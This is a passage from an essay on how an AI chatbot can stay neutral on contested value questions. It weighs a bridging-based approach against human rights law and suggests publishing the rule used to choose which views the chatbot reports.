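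Stray and colleagues offer a way to judge the content too, by treating an answer as neutral when both sides approve of it about equally. This has the appeal of giving a small persecuted group as much say as the majority, but it would give a small group of bigots the same say. Appealing to human rights law, as the Oversight Board does, can exclude some bigoted views, because a company has little reason to respect a norm that denies other people their rights. But some governments reject parts of that law, and it offers little guidance on questions such as whether a grown daughter should move home.

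The chatbot can at least tell the nurse who holds the values it reports, and explain what she and her father might lose with each choice, without saying where her duty lies. The company still has to decide which views to include. If it publishes the rule it used to choose them, people in Japan can argue with the rule.
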